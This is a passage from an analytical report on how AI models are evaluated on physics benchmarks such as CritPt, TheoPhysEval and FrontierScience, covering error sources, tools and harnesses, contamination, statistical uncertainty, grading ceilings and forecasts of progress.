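In some cases the model did the physics correctly but answered a different question. One HLE-Physics problem concerns vacuum diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. Each diagram has a whole number called its symmetry factor, and the problem asks for the sum of three of them. In all four attempts, the model found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but it added their reciprocals instead and got 35/384. In a PHYBench problem about sodium light passing through two slits, the model used a wavelength in all four attempts that the question explicitly excluded.

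Other answers were correct in only some of the cases the question allowed. In all four attempts at a CMT-Benchmark problem, the model accepted the claim that a system of electrons on a lattice is superconducting. But the question allowed the hopping strength, which determines how easily electrons move between sites, to be zero. Electrons may then still form pairs, but they cannot move, so the system cannot superconduct. In CritPt's challenge 18, the parameters that describe how particles respond to light can be complex numbers. The model left out their complex phases and so lost terms that can change the sign of the result.

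The model also used valid results where they did not apply. In one HLE-Physics problem, a projectile explodes in flight. In all four attempts, the model assumed that the fragments' average landing position follows from the path of their centre of mass. This is true only if the fragments land at the same time.

To see why, suppose a shell moving horizontally at 10 metres per second explodes 20 metres above the ground into two equal pieces. One piece starts upwards at 15 metres per second and the other downwards at the same speed. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared, the pieces land after 4 seconds and 1 second, at distances of 40 and 10 metres, which average 25 metres. An unexploded shell would have fallen for 2 seconds and landed at 20 metres, which is the answer the centre-of-mass argument gives. The argument fails because the ground stops one piece while the other is still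 in the air.

On an HLE-Physics problem about the spectral action, a way of deriving physical laws from geometry, three of the four attempts took a minus sign from a published paper. The paper was correct, but it calculated a slightly different quantity.

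## How tools, computing effort and memorised literature affect scores

A model's score can rise even when its reasoning is no better. Testers may give it a code interpreter or web search, let it use more computation on each problem, or run it in a harness that checks its work. The model may also have learned the relevant papers, or even the test answers, during training.

### Code and web search on CritPt

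In 2025 Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5 on CritPt at high effort with three sets of tools. The percentages below come from the first version of their results. In the checkpoint column, the model could build only on its own earlier answers.

| Tools | Full challenges | Challenges solved in at least 4 of 5 runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.9 | 14.4 |
| Code | 9.4 | 5.7 | 18.7 |
| Code and web search | 11.7 | 8.6 | 20.8 |

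The later figures for full challenges are slightly higher but rise in steps of about the same size. Using code more than doubled the first score on full challenges but raised the checkpoint score by less than a third. The two gains are close in absolute terms, at 5.4 and 4.3 percentage points, so the first score doubled mainly because it started very low.

The public challenge on quantum error detection shows how running a program can help. Each of the circuit's five CNOT gates either works or produces one of 15 errors, so there are 16⁵, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A short program can go through all of them, discard those that the quantum code detects and add up the probabilities of the rest. A model that can't run programs has to find a shortcut and then do several pages of algebra without a mistake. Both methods lead to the same formula, but only the second tests whether the model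 can do the algebra.

Physicists use computers too, so the score with code is probably closer to what a researcher would experience. But it measures something different from a score without code, so Artificial Analysis's scores for the original CritPt (no tools) and CritPt v2 (with Python) cannot form one curve. To link them, a tester would have to run the same model on both sets of problems, with and without code, and grade all four tests the same way.

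GPT-5 got only eight more answers right out of 350 when it had web search as well as code. Zhu and colleagues take this to confirm that CritPt's answers cannot be looked up. But web search would also add little if the model had already memorised the relevant papers, or if it searched badly.

### An agent with nine roles

Hugging Face designed its physics-intern harness to work like a small research group. It divides the work among nine roles, each with its own instructions and only the information it needs:

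1. A surveyor lists useful methods and known pitfalls. A planner then writes a strategy and a list of checks that the answer must pass, such as having the right units.
2. An orchestrator chooses the next question and sends it to a researcher, which works by derivation, or to a "computer", which writes and runs Python.
3. A reviewer looks for faults in each result. Results that pass become established, and later steps can build on them.
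4. A senior critic periodically looks for contradictions and weaknesses in the strategy. If it challenges an established result, an adjudicator decides whether the result stands.
5. A formatter writes the final answer in the form the benchmark requires.

Hugging Face first tried the harness on the quantum error detection challenge, using Gemini 3 Flash. On its own, the model was right in 2 of 40 attempts. Most of the wrong answers gave a fidelity of exactly 1, which would mean that noisy gates do no harm. Another was a formula that gives 25 when the error rate p is zero. Fidelity cannot exceed 1, so substituting p = 0 would have exposed the mistake.

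With physics-intern, the same model was right in all 20 attempts. The reviewing roles also made mistakes. In one run, the critic wrongly objected that the correct formula gave a fidelity of about 6.78 at p = 15/16. The adjudicator recalculated the value, got about 0.25 and dismissed the objection.

Hugging Face also tested two simpler systems on this challenge:

| System, all with Gemini 3 Flash | Success rate |
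|---|---|
| One call to the model | 5% |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation, which combines many attempts | 35% |
| AutoPhysicist, a manager that writes instructions for its own helpers | 85% |
| physics-intern | 100% |

Recursive Self-Aggregation cost about 20 times as much as a single call. It often failed because most of the first attempts shared the same wrong answer, and combining them only reproduced it. More computing alone therefore does not explain physics-intern's result. But AutoPhysicist and physics-intern could both run Python, which suits problems that a program can solve by checking every case. Hugging Face did not include a model working alone with the ability to run code in this comparison, so the benefit of dividing the work into roles remains uncertain.

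On the full benchmark, the harness raised the scores of all three models that Hugging Face tried. The scores without the harness come from the public leaderboard.

| Model | Alone | With physics-intern | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 15.7% | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0% | 21.4% | 13.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% | 13.7 |

The scores with physics-intern correspond to 11, 15 and 22 challenges out of 70, so they probably come from one attempt at each challenge, whereas the leaderboard averages five attempts. In a single run, one challenge is worth 1.4 points, which is more than physics-intern's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro in May 2026.

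Part of Kimi's gain may have come from being able to write more tokens. When Hugging Face ran Kimi alone on its own hardware, the model hit a limit of 65,536 output tokens before answering 56 of the 70 challenges. It got 4 of the other 14 right. Under physics-intern, the same limit applied to each call instead of the whole solution. However, Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow, and Kimi still scored only 8.0% on the leaderboard. Unless the developer's limit was also low, a higher limit alone would not have produced 21.4%.

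The rest of the gain comes from some mixture of code, extra computing and checking. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three checking roles produced 37% of the output, about as much as the two calculation roles.

Hugging Face's early trials suggest that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 benefit less from the harness, possibly because their training already made them better at such problems. A harness's effect therefore depends on which mistakes the model makes when working alone, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every agent's score.

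### Reasoning effort and cost

GPT-5 scored much higher on CritPt with more reasoning effort. At minimal effort, where it used no reasoning tokens, it got none of its 350 attempts at the challenges right. At high effort, it got 14 right in the first version of the results. Its checkpoint score rose from 2.8% to 14.4%.

Scores differ much less between the top settings of a newer model. Claude Fable 5.2's leaderboard scores correspond to 115 correct answers at High, 125 at xhigh and 124 at Max. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, two runs at the same setting would typically differ by about ten answers. The real variation is probably smaller, because models solve some challenges every time and others never. The gain from High to xhigh may therefore be genuine, but the drop of one answer at Max is too small to matter.

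Extra effort may help Fable 5.2 very little at these levels, or the original CritPt may miss most of the benefit. Leaderboard scores are only about a third of the scores on corrected problems, so a real gain of nine points might show up as three. Even on the corrected problems, the possible gain from choosing among repeated attempts is limited. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.5% and solved 94.4% of the problems in at least one of four attempts, so a perfect method of picking the best attempt would add only about seven points.

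Spending more does not reliably buy a higher score when the systems differ. Hugging Face gives these approximate costs for CritPt in spring 2026:

| System | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 with physics-intern | 21.4% | $4 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 25.7% | $10 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 30.6% | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with physics-intern | 31.4% | under $5 |

Costs on TheoPhysEval were similar or lower. Chandra and colleagues ran each of their five agents at its highest effort setting and put no limit on tokens or spending. With internet access, GPT-6 Astra cost $2.33 and wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem. A long solution can be a sign that a model is struggling. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, wrote about 460,000 tokens per problem, 25 times as many as GPT-6 Astra, but solved little more than half as many problems.

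DeepSeek's tokens are cheap, so each problem cost $0.75. The cost per correct answer was $1.39 for DeepSeek and $2.37 for Astra. DeepSeek is the better bargain only if nobody has to find out which 23 of its 50 answers are wrong. For problems that take an expert up to a day, the checking would cost far more than the computing.

### TheoPhysEval with and without the internet

Chandra and colleagues ran every agent on all 50 problems twice. Agents could search the web and use local tools such as Python on the "realistic track", but had only the local tools on the "isolated track". An automated review of the isolated runs found no case of an agent getting around the restriction.

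| Agent | Solved with internet | Solved without | Cost per problem, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 (98%) | 46 (92%) | $2.33, $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 (92%) | 46 (92%) | $4.81, $5.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 (68%) | 31 (62%) | $1.90, $1.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 (54%) | 25 (50%) | $0.75, $0.72 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 (42%) | 26 (52%) | $6.23, $7.43 |

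The costs for GLM are calculated at list prices, but the team used a subscription and paid $180 for both tracks.

Together, the agents solved 177 of 250 problems with the internet and 174 without it. Each agent had only one run per track, so chance could account for most of the individual differences. Astra solved three problems with the internet that it failed without it, and there were no problems it solved only without the internet. If internet access made no difference, three such differences would all favour it one time in eight.

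GLM scored higher without internet access, mostly because of a series of linked problems on electronic structure. With access, it made a sign error early in the series and carried it into later problems. The prompts for these problems already included some of the key references, so working offline was less of a disadvantage.

Opus 5.5 had the same total on both tracks but solved slightly different problems. With internet access, it took the starting conditions for one calculation from a related paper, even though the question specified different ones, a mistake it did not make offline. On another problem, it repeatedly ran out of output tokens with internet access but succeeded without it.

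The black-string problem shows a similar trade-off. Access to the published paper helped Gemini and GLM find the right kind of quantity, but they used formulas for the wrong number of dimensions. Without the internet, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated the lengths of curves when the question required the areas of surfaces. Lengths would have been right in a space with one dimension fewer.

### Recalling formulas or deriving them again

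Many TheoPhysEval problems require detailed formulas that appear in papers but not in the prompt. Chandra and colleagues infer from the small difference between the tracks that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The models might instead derive the formulas from general principles, as a strong theorist sometimes can.

Notation is the best evidence that models draw on memorised literature, because a solver can derive an equation but not the meaning an author chose for a symbol. One problem asks for the smallest allowed frequencies of a system and uses symbols defined in a background paper. Chandra and colleagues say that a person could not attempt it without reading that paper.

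Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all failed that problem offline, and DeepSeek solved it once it had internet access. Only Astra and Opus could have solved it from memory, so the argument is stronger for those two than for models in general. Even they may have remembered what the symbols meant and derived the rest.

An agent that has to derive formulas it could otherwise look up should write more on the isolated track, where it is offline. Astra read 35% fewer tokens on that track but wrote only 9% more. The increase in writing was 5% or less for Opus, Gemini and DeepSeek, and 40% for GLM. These figures suggest that most of the agents recalled formulas rather than derived them, but the evidence is weak because an agent might derive formulas even when it could look them up.

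A better test would sort the problems by the age of the papers behind them. One TheoPhysEval problem, on a system of fermions in one dimension, is meant to be solved with a construction from a May 2026 paper. Astra came out in September, so it had much less opportunity to learn from that paper than from one published in 2021. If offline scores were just as high on problems based on very recent papers, and the methods did not also appear in older work, derivation would be a better explanation than memory. Sharply lower scores on those problems would suggest that the model relied on memory for the older ones.

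The strongest models most likely recall the general framework and many standard formulas, then derive what the new problem requires. Recall alone would not be enough to solve the problems that contributors adapted from published calculations.

Memorising the literature is different from contamination. Physicists also learn published results and use them in new calculations, and nobody considers that cheating. But memorisation affects what a score can predict, because a model that depends on remembered methods may do much worse in a field with few published papers, even if it has never seen any test answers.

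### How unpublished problems can leak

Test answers can reach a model's developer before anyone publishes them. CritPt's contributors all had access to leading AI models, and Zhu's team encouraged them to experiment with these models. A physicist who enters a draft problem into a chatbot and then corrects its answer gives the provider the problem and the solution. Whether this material ends up in training data depends on the provider's rules and the user's settings. The same applies to the TheoPhysEval contributors who used AI tools.

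The solution to one TheoPhysEval problem was published after Chandra and colleagues had finished their tests, and they expect solutions to other problems to be published too. That solution cannot have affected the scores they reported, but future models may train on these papers. A high score in 2027 would be harder to interpret than the same score in October 2026, because the model might have memorised some of the solutions.

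A private grading server can also reveal answers through repeated submissions. CritPt's server returns only a total score, but a developer could resubmit with only one of the 70 answers changed. If the total rises by one seventieth, or 1.4 points, the new answer is correct. Suppose a model has produced five different answers to every challenge. Submitting one full set and then testing the other four answers to each challenge would take 1 + 4 × 70 = 281 submissions. At ten a day, one account could finish in 29 days.

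The developer would then know the accepted answer to every challenge the model had solved at least once, and could train on those answers. The method cannot uncover an answer the model never produced. The leaderboard scores show no sign that anyone has done this successfully. Training on confirmed answers should produce a sudden jump, but the top score has risen by less than six points since March 2026.

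### Looking for signs of contamination

A direct way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems its developer has seen with its scores on problems the developer has not seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* allows this comparison in mathematics. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the tier's 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

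That is 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the accessible ones, whereas contamination would produce a higher score on the accessible ones. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the hidden problems might be easier. Still, access to the solutions clearly did not give GPT-5 Pro a large advantage.

Another useful test is to change a problem so that it needs a new answer. A model that has memorised the old answer will tend to repeat it, while one that understands the method should be able to adapt. Many TheoPhysEval problems already work this way. The test can catch mistakes like Opus's use of the wrong starting conditions, where reliance on a source lowered the score.

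Errors in answer keys can also help detect memorisation. If a model gives a wrong answer that is hard to guess and matches the published key exactly, it has probably seen the key. In the HLE-Physics question about four stars, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct value instead of the key's impossible one, so it was not repeating a memorised key on that question.

The review of HLE-Physics covered only questions the model had failed, so it could not have found a memorised wrong answer that matched the answer key and was marked correct. CMT-Benchmark is a fairer sample because reviewers examined all its problems. The 20 problems without defects can account for at most 80 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 122 accepted answers, so at least 42 came from problems with defects. Some of those defects were missing assumptions, and the model may have made the same assumption as the problem's author. Any accepted answer that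 is definitely wrong would deserve a closer look.

### Training on similar problems

A developer can also raise a model's benchmark score without training it on any of the benchmark's problems. Suppose the developer hires physicists to write several thousand exercises that require adapting a published calculation to a different number of dimensions. A model trained on them will probably do better on the black-string problem, even if it has never seen that problem or its answer. It may also learn habits, such as checking limiting cases and following instructions about units, that help on almost any test of this kind.

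This is a real improvement for a physicist who needs calculations like these, but the higher score is misleading as evidence of broader ability. Similarly, a student who has practised hundreds of past papers may have learned the subject, but their exam result will overstate how well they handle unfamiliar types of question.

Comparing gains on different kinds of physics task would help to separate the effect of targeted training from broader improvement. If a model's score rose by 30 points on adapted calculations and by 5 on interpreting experimental data, training aimed at such calculations would be a plausible explanation. Similar gains on both would suggest a broader improvement, unless the developer had also trained the model on data interpretation.

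High scores on corrected versions of CritPt, whose problem statements have been public since 2025, are unlikely to come mainly from preparation for that one test. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, and OpenAI could not have tuned the released model to the published set. The company published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, and the finished problem set appeared in October. Training on a wide range of expert-written calculations could still have raised scores on both benchmarks.

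## How to measure the speed of progress from a few scores

The best published CritPt score was 4.0% in September 2025, 30.6% in May 2026 and 35.7% in November 2026. Dividing each gain by the number of months it took gives two rates, in percentage points per month:

$$\frac{30.6-4.0}{8}\approx 3.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{35.7-30.6}{6}\approx 0.85.$$

By this measure, progress slowed to about a quarter of its earlier pace.

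The size of the slowdown depends on where one splits the period. GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 30% in March, so a split there gives 4.3 points a month before and 0.7 after, a sixfold slowdown instead of a fourfold one. Two straight lines can also always fit three scores perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the trend changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test, fitting each candidate curve to at least four or five early results and then checking how well it predicts later ones. CritPt has barely enough record scores for this test.

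### Percentages and log-odds

The same gain in percentage points can reflect different gains in ability, depending on a model's starting score. If most problems on a test are of medium difficulty, a small improvement lets a model that scores 50% solve many more of them. The same improvement adds little to the score of a model near 0%, for which almost every problem is still too hard, or near 100%, which has few problems left to solve. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off for test designers. A thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level, but almost none between models far above or below it. Spreading the questions over more levels of difficulty widens the range but makes the results noisier at each level.

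Log-odds are a common way to allow for this. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. For a score p, written as a fraction,

$$L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to L, but its effect on the percentage varies:

| Score before | Score after the odds double | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.7% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 46% | 16 |
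| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

The link to ability comes from a simple model of test scores that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used to compare benchmarks. They assume that

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. Taking the log-odds of both sides gives L = α(C − D). On any one benchmark, equal steps in log-odds are then equal steps in capability. This follows from the assumed S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose partly for its simplicity.

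The three CritPt scores of 4.0%, 30.6% and 35.7% have log-odds of −3.18, −0.82 and −0.59. The log-odds therefore rose by 0.29 per month until May and by 0.04 per month afterwards, a slowdown by a factor of nearly eight. The slowdown is larger in log-odds than in percentage points because the first rise multiplied the odds by more than ten and the second by only 1.3.

Log-odds also magnify small errors in scores near zero. The gap between GPT-5's two published scores, 4.0% and 5.7%, is 0.37 in log-odds, which is more than the gain from May to November 2026.

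### How much of a difference chance can produce

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing on problems of the same kind would give. For n problems with k attempts each,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nk}\,\big[1+(k-1)r\big]},$$

where r is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. At a CritPt score of 32%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points if all 350 attempts are independent (r = 0). If a model always succeeds or always fails on a given problem (r = 1), the extra attempts add no information, and the standard error for the 70 problems is 5.6 points.

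The true value is probably nearer the upper end. GPT-5 with code and web search averaged 12.6% and solved 10.0% of the challenges in at least four of five runs. If every attempt at every challenge had an independent 12.6% chance of success, it would have done so on only about 0.1% of them. The 12.6% and 10.0% figures imply that r is between roughly 0.4 and 0.9. If newer models are equally consistent, the standard error for a score of 32% is between 4.0 and 5.3 points.

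The formula treats any two attempts at the same problem as equally correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes the same assumption for groups of related questions, but says it is only an approximation when some groups are more strongly correlated internally than others. TheoPhysEval's linked problems on electronic structure form such a group, because one early sign error can make several answers wrong.

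The difference between two models' scores includes the errors of both, so its standard error would be 3.5 to 7.9 points if the two scores were independent. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.4 points, less than one standard error, which is weak evidence that it is better at these problems. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors, which here means at least 7 points and possibly 16. The gain of 5.1 points since May is also below that threshold. The earlier gain of 26.6 points exceeds it, even with the largest plausible error.

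### Comparing models problem by problem

These calculations ignore the fact that both models took the same test. If the 70 problems happen to be unusually hard, both scores suffer, and much of the bad luck cancels out in the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting the standard error of the difference, which for models A and B is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B},$$

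where ρ is the correlation between their results across problems. If each score has an error of 5.6 points and ρ is 0.5, the error of the difference falls from 7.9 to 5.6 points. Reducing it as much without this comparison would take twice as many problems.

Suppose model A solves 28 of 70 problems and model B solves 20, with one attempt at each problem. A leads by 11.4 points, but the standard error without pairing is 8.0 points, so the totals alone are inconclusive. The strength of the evidence also depends on which problems each model solved. If A solved all 20 of B's problems and eight more, the evidence that A is better is strong, because two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If instead A solved 18 problems that B missed and B solved 10 that A missed, the evidence is weak, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about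 18% of the time.

Counting disagreements is also safer than the usual bell-curve approximation for a test as small as CritPt, which has 70 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the approximation for tests with more than 100. But CritPt's server does not release results for individual challenges, so nobody can count disagreements from the public leaderboard.

### What a low ceiling does to the rate

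More attempts reduce random error, but they cannot correct a grader that rejects right answers every time. If a benchmark can give credit for only a share c of correct answers, then

$$\text{observed score}=c\times\text{true score}.$$

Ansari and colleagues list original and corrected CritPt scores for six models but do not calculate a ceiling. Dividing a model's original score by its corrected score gives a rough estimate of the ceiling, c. The last column below shows how much each model's log-odds rose after correction.

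| Model | Original ÷ corrected score | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.37 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.19 | 1.9 |

Except for Qwen's, the ratios are close to the level at which leaderboard scores stalled. The models also keep their order, as expected if a ceiling reduces every score by about the same factor.

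If the corrected test were simply easier, all six models should have gained about the same amount in log-odds. GPT-5.6 Sol gained twice as much as GLM-5.3-Flash, which better fits a ceiling on the original test, since a ceiling holds back strong models most. But Qwen scored 5.4% on the original, and a ceiling of 0.36 would predict about 10%. Chance may account for some of the difference, or Qwen may have had more trouble with the original answer format.

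The estimate is rough because the two tests differed in more than grading. Tools may have raised some of the corrected scores and made c look too low, but Gemini had no tools and has a lower ratio than the four models that did. If all five models had failed all 16 problems missing from the corrected set, their values of c would be between 0.42 and 0.50.

To correct a rate for the ceiling, divide each score by c before taking log-odds. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment to a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, where it also subtracted the score that guessing would produce. CritPt's answers are hard to guess, so that part is unnecessary here. The results for CritPt, in log-odds per month, are:

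| Assumed ceiling c | September 2025 to May 2026 | May to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no ceiling) | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

If the ceiling is 0.50, progress still slowed sharply. If it is 0.38, the pace of progress halved, and if it is 0.36, progress did not slow at all. The existing scores are not enough to distinguish ceilings only 0.02 apart, so the original CritPt is almost useless for measuring the pace of progress after May 2026. The slowdown in its scores is compatible with anything from a near-halt to steady improvement.

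### Record scores and changes of test

A leaderboard's top score is biased upwards because the model that gets it is often lucky as well as good. Suppose several models are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 2 points. On average, the best of five will score 2.3 points above their true level, and the best of 50 will score 4.5 points above it. The record would therefore rise by about 2 points as testers went from five models to 50, even though the new models were no better.

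Claude Fable 5.2's three entries at the top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard average 34.7%, one percentage point below the record. Averaging may correct too much, because the lowest entry used less computing power. A fairer approach is to choose one effort setting before seeing the results and use it for every model in the series.

Frequent releases can also distort a trend. If a company releases small upgrades every month instead of one large upgrade a year, the record score rises earlier and the trend has more data points, even if the technology is improving at the same rate. Epoch AI's analysts checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive records and reading off a value for every day, and their main conclusions still held.

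Combining scores from different versions of a test can cause much larger errors. A chart that connected GPT-5.6 Sol's original CritPt score from July 2026 to its corrected score from September would show a gain of 28 points a month, even though the model had not changed. Adding a fixed amount to each model's log-odds does not correctly convert scores from one version to the other, because the six models' log-odds rose by different amounts, from 1.3 to 2.7.

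### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so a trend can continue after individual tests saturate. It uses a statistical model developed by Ho and colleagues, which gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. If one AI model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, test B links A and C. In their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They left out AI models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

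The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, because stretching or shifting the scale leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. There is no maximum, and a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

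According to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The rate for models without such training was 6 points a year. Extending the faster trend to 12 November 2026 gives 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 that month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This is well above the trend line but just inside the interval, so it suggests another acceleration but does not firmly establish one. In simulated data with no acceleration, the detection method used by Ho and colleagues still found one 38% of the time on average.

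The index is a useful check on CritPt. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the index, about 12 points above GPT-5, and Fable 5.2 scored about 12 points above GPT-5.5 Pro. General capability therefore rose by about the same amount in both periods, but the CritPt record rose by 27 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second.

If CritPt had no ceiling and its log-odds had kept rising with the index as they did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 84%, or 78% if the calculation starts from GPT-5's revised score. It scored 35.7%. It is much more likely that the original CritPt failed to measure most of the progress in physics than that this progress fell far behind progress elsewhere, because scores on the corrected problems are high.

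The index cannot prove this because it does not measure physics separately, and one number cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. The acceleration since 2024 is also clearest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, although there were few early scores to compare with.

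Errors and narrow coverage in the benchmarks carry over into the index. Developers can raise a model's index score by training it for particular tests, and adding two similar benchmarks counts their shared skill twice. A high index score also does not guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two top-ranked models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

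### How forecasts of benchmark scores have fared

Many recent forecasts underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

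In forecasts he began making in August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts were higher than most. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked realistic in October.

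Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old and new trends. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. He now considers a rise from 2% to 4% comparable to one from 10% to 20%, rather than to one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds those three gains are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20, so treating doublings as comparable works well at low scores. It fails at higher scores, where doubling from 40% to 80% is a gain of 1.79.

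Some of the unexpected rise on FrontierMath may have come from a better answer key. Epoch AI corrected a large share of the benchmark's problems in June 2026, after the 40% score and before the 94% score. If the 94% score is for the corrected version, the rise somewhat overstates the speed of progress in mathematics.

Other forecasts were more accurate or were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close for most of the other benchmarks but 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults. The forecasters' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found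 that progress on that benchmark had been surprisingly slow.

Extrapolating CritPt scores in May 2026 would also have given too high a forecast. Continuing the gain of 3.3 points a month gives 51% for November, and continuing the trend in log-odds gives 72%, but the leaderboard reached only 35.7%. A forecaster could have been right about how fast models would improve at physics and still missed the score by a wide margin, because the score also depended on how many correct answers the benchmark's grading could mark as correct.

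## Benchmarks that ask for research work instead of a single answer

A CritPt score measures only how often a model gets the final answer right. Physicists also choose methods, search the literature and write up their results. Since late 2025, several groups have built benchmarks that include some of this work. Checking a single final answer cannot assess it, so these groups grade with lists of criteria, automatic tests or both.

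### Marking criteria instead of an answer key

OpenAI released FrontierScience, a set of problems in physics, chemistry and biology, in December 2025. The set has two tracks (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026). The Olympiad track has 100 questions written by former medallists and national team coaches, and the answer to each physics question is a single number or formula. The Research track has 60 problems, 20 per subject, written by professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Each problem resembles one part of a research project, and that part would take a scientist at least three to five hours.

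A Research answer can run to several pages. An AI judge, GPT-5, scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria worth ten points in total. An attempt that earns at least seven points counts as a success.

One of the physics problems is about waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles, that travel at right angles to a magnetic field. The solver derives a general formula for the wave frequency ω and then simplifies it for electrons that are almost cold. One rubric item gives a point for the first correction due to the electrons' temperature. Let Ω be the frequency at which electrons circle in the magnetic field, and ω_p the frequency at which they oscillate after something displaces them. With P = ω_p²/Ω² and a dimensionless measure of temperature μ, the correct result is

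$$\left(\frac{\omega}{\Omega}\right)^2\approx 1+P-\frac{3P}{3-P}\,\mu.$$

The printed rubric has an extra factor of Ω² in the last term, so that term's units do not match the others. A physicist marking the answer would probably notice the error. But the AI judge is instructed to follow the rubric even where it seems wrong, so a correct answer could lose the point. Single-answer keys contain errors too, but a rubric with about ten items has more places for them.

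A rubric rewards partial progress. A solver who derived the general formula but simplified it wrongly would keep the point for the formula. But the final score counts only whether each answer reached the pass mark, so a model that earned 6.5 points on every problem would score 0%, and one that earned 7 would score 100%.

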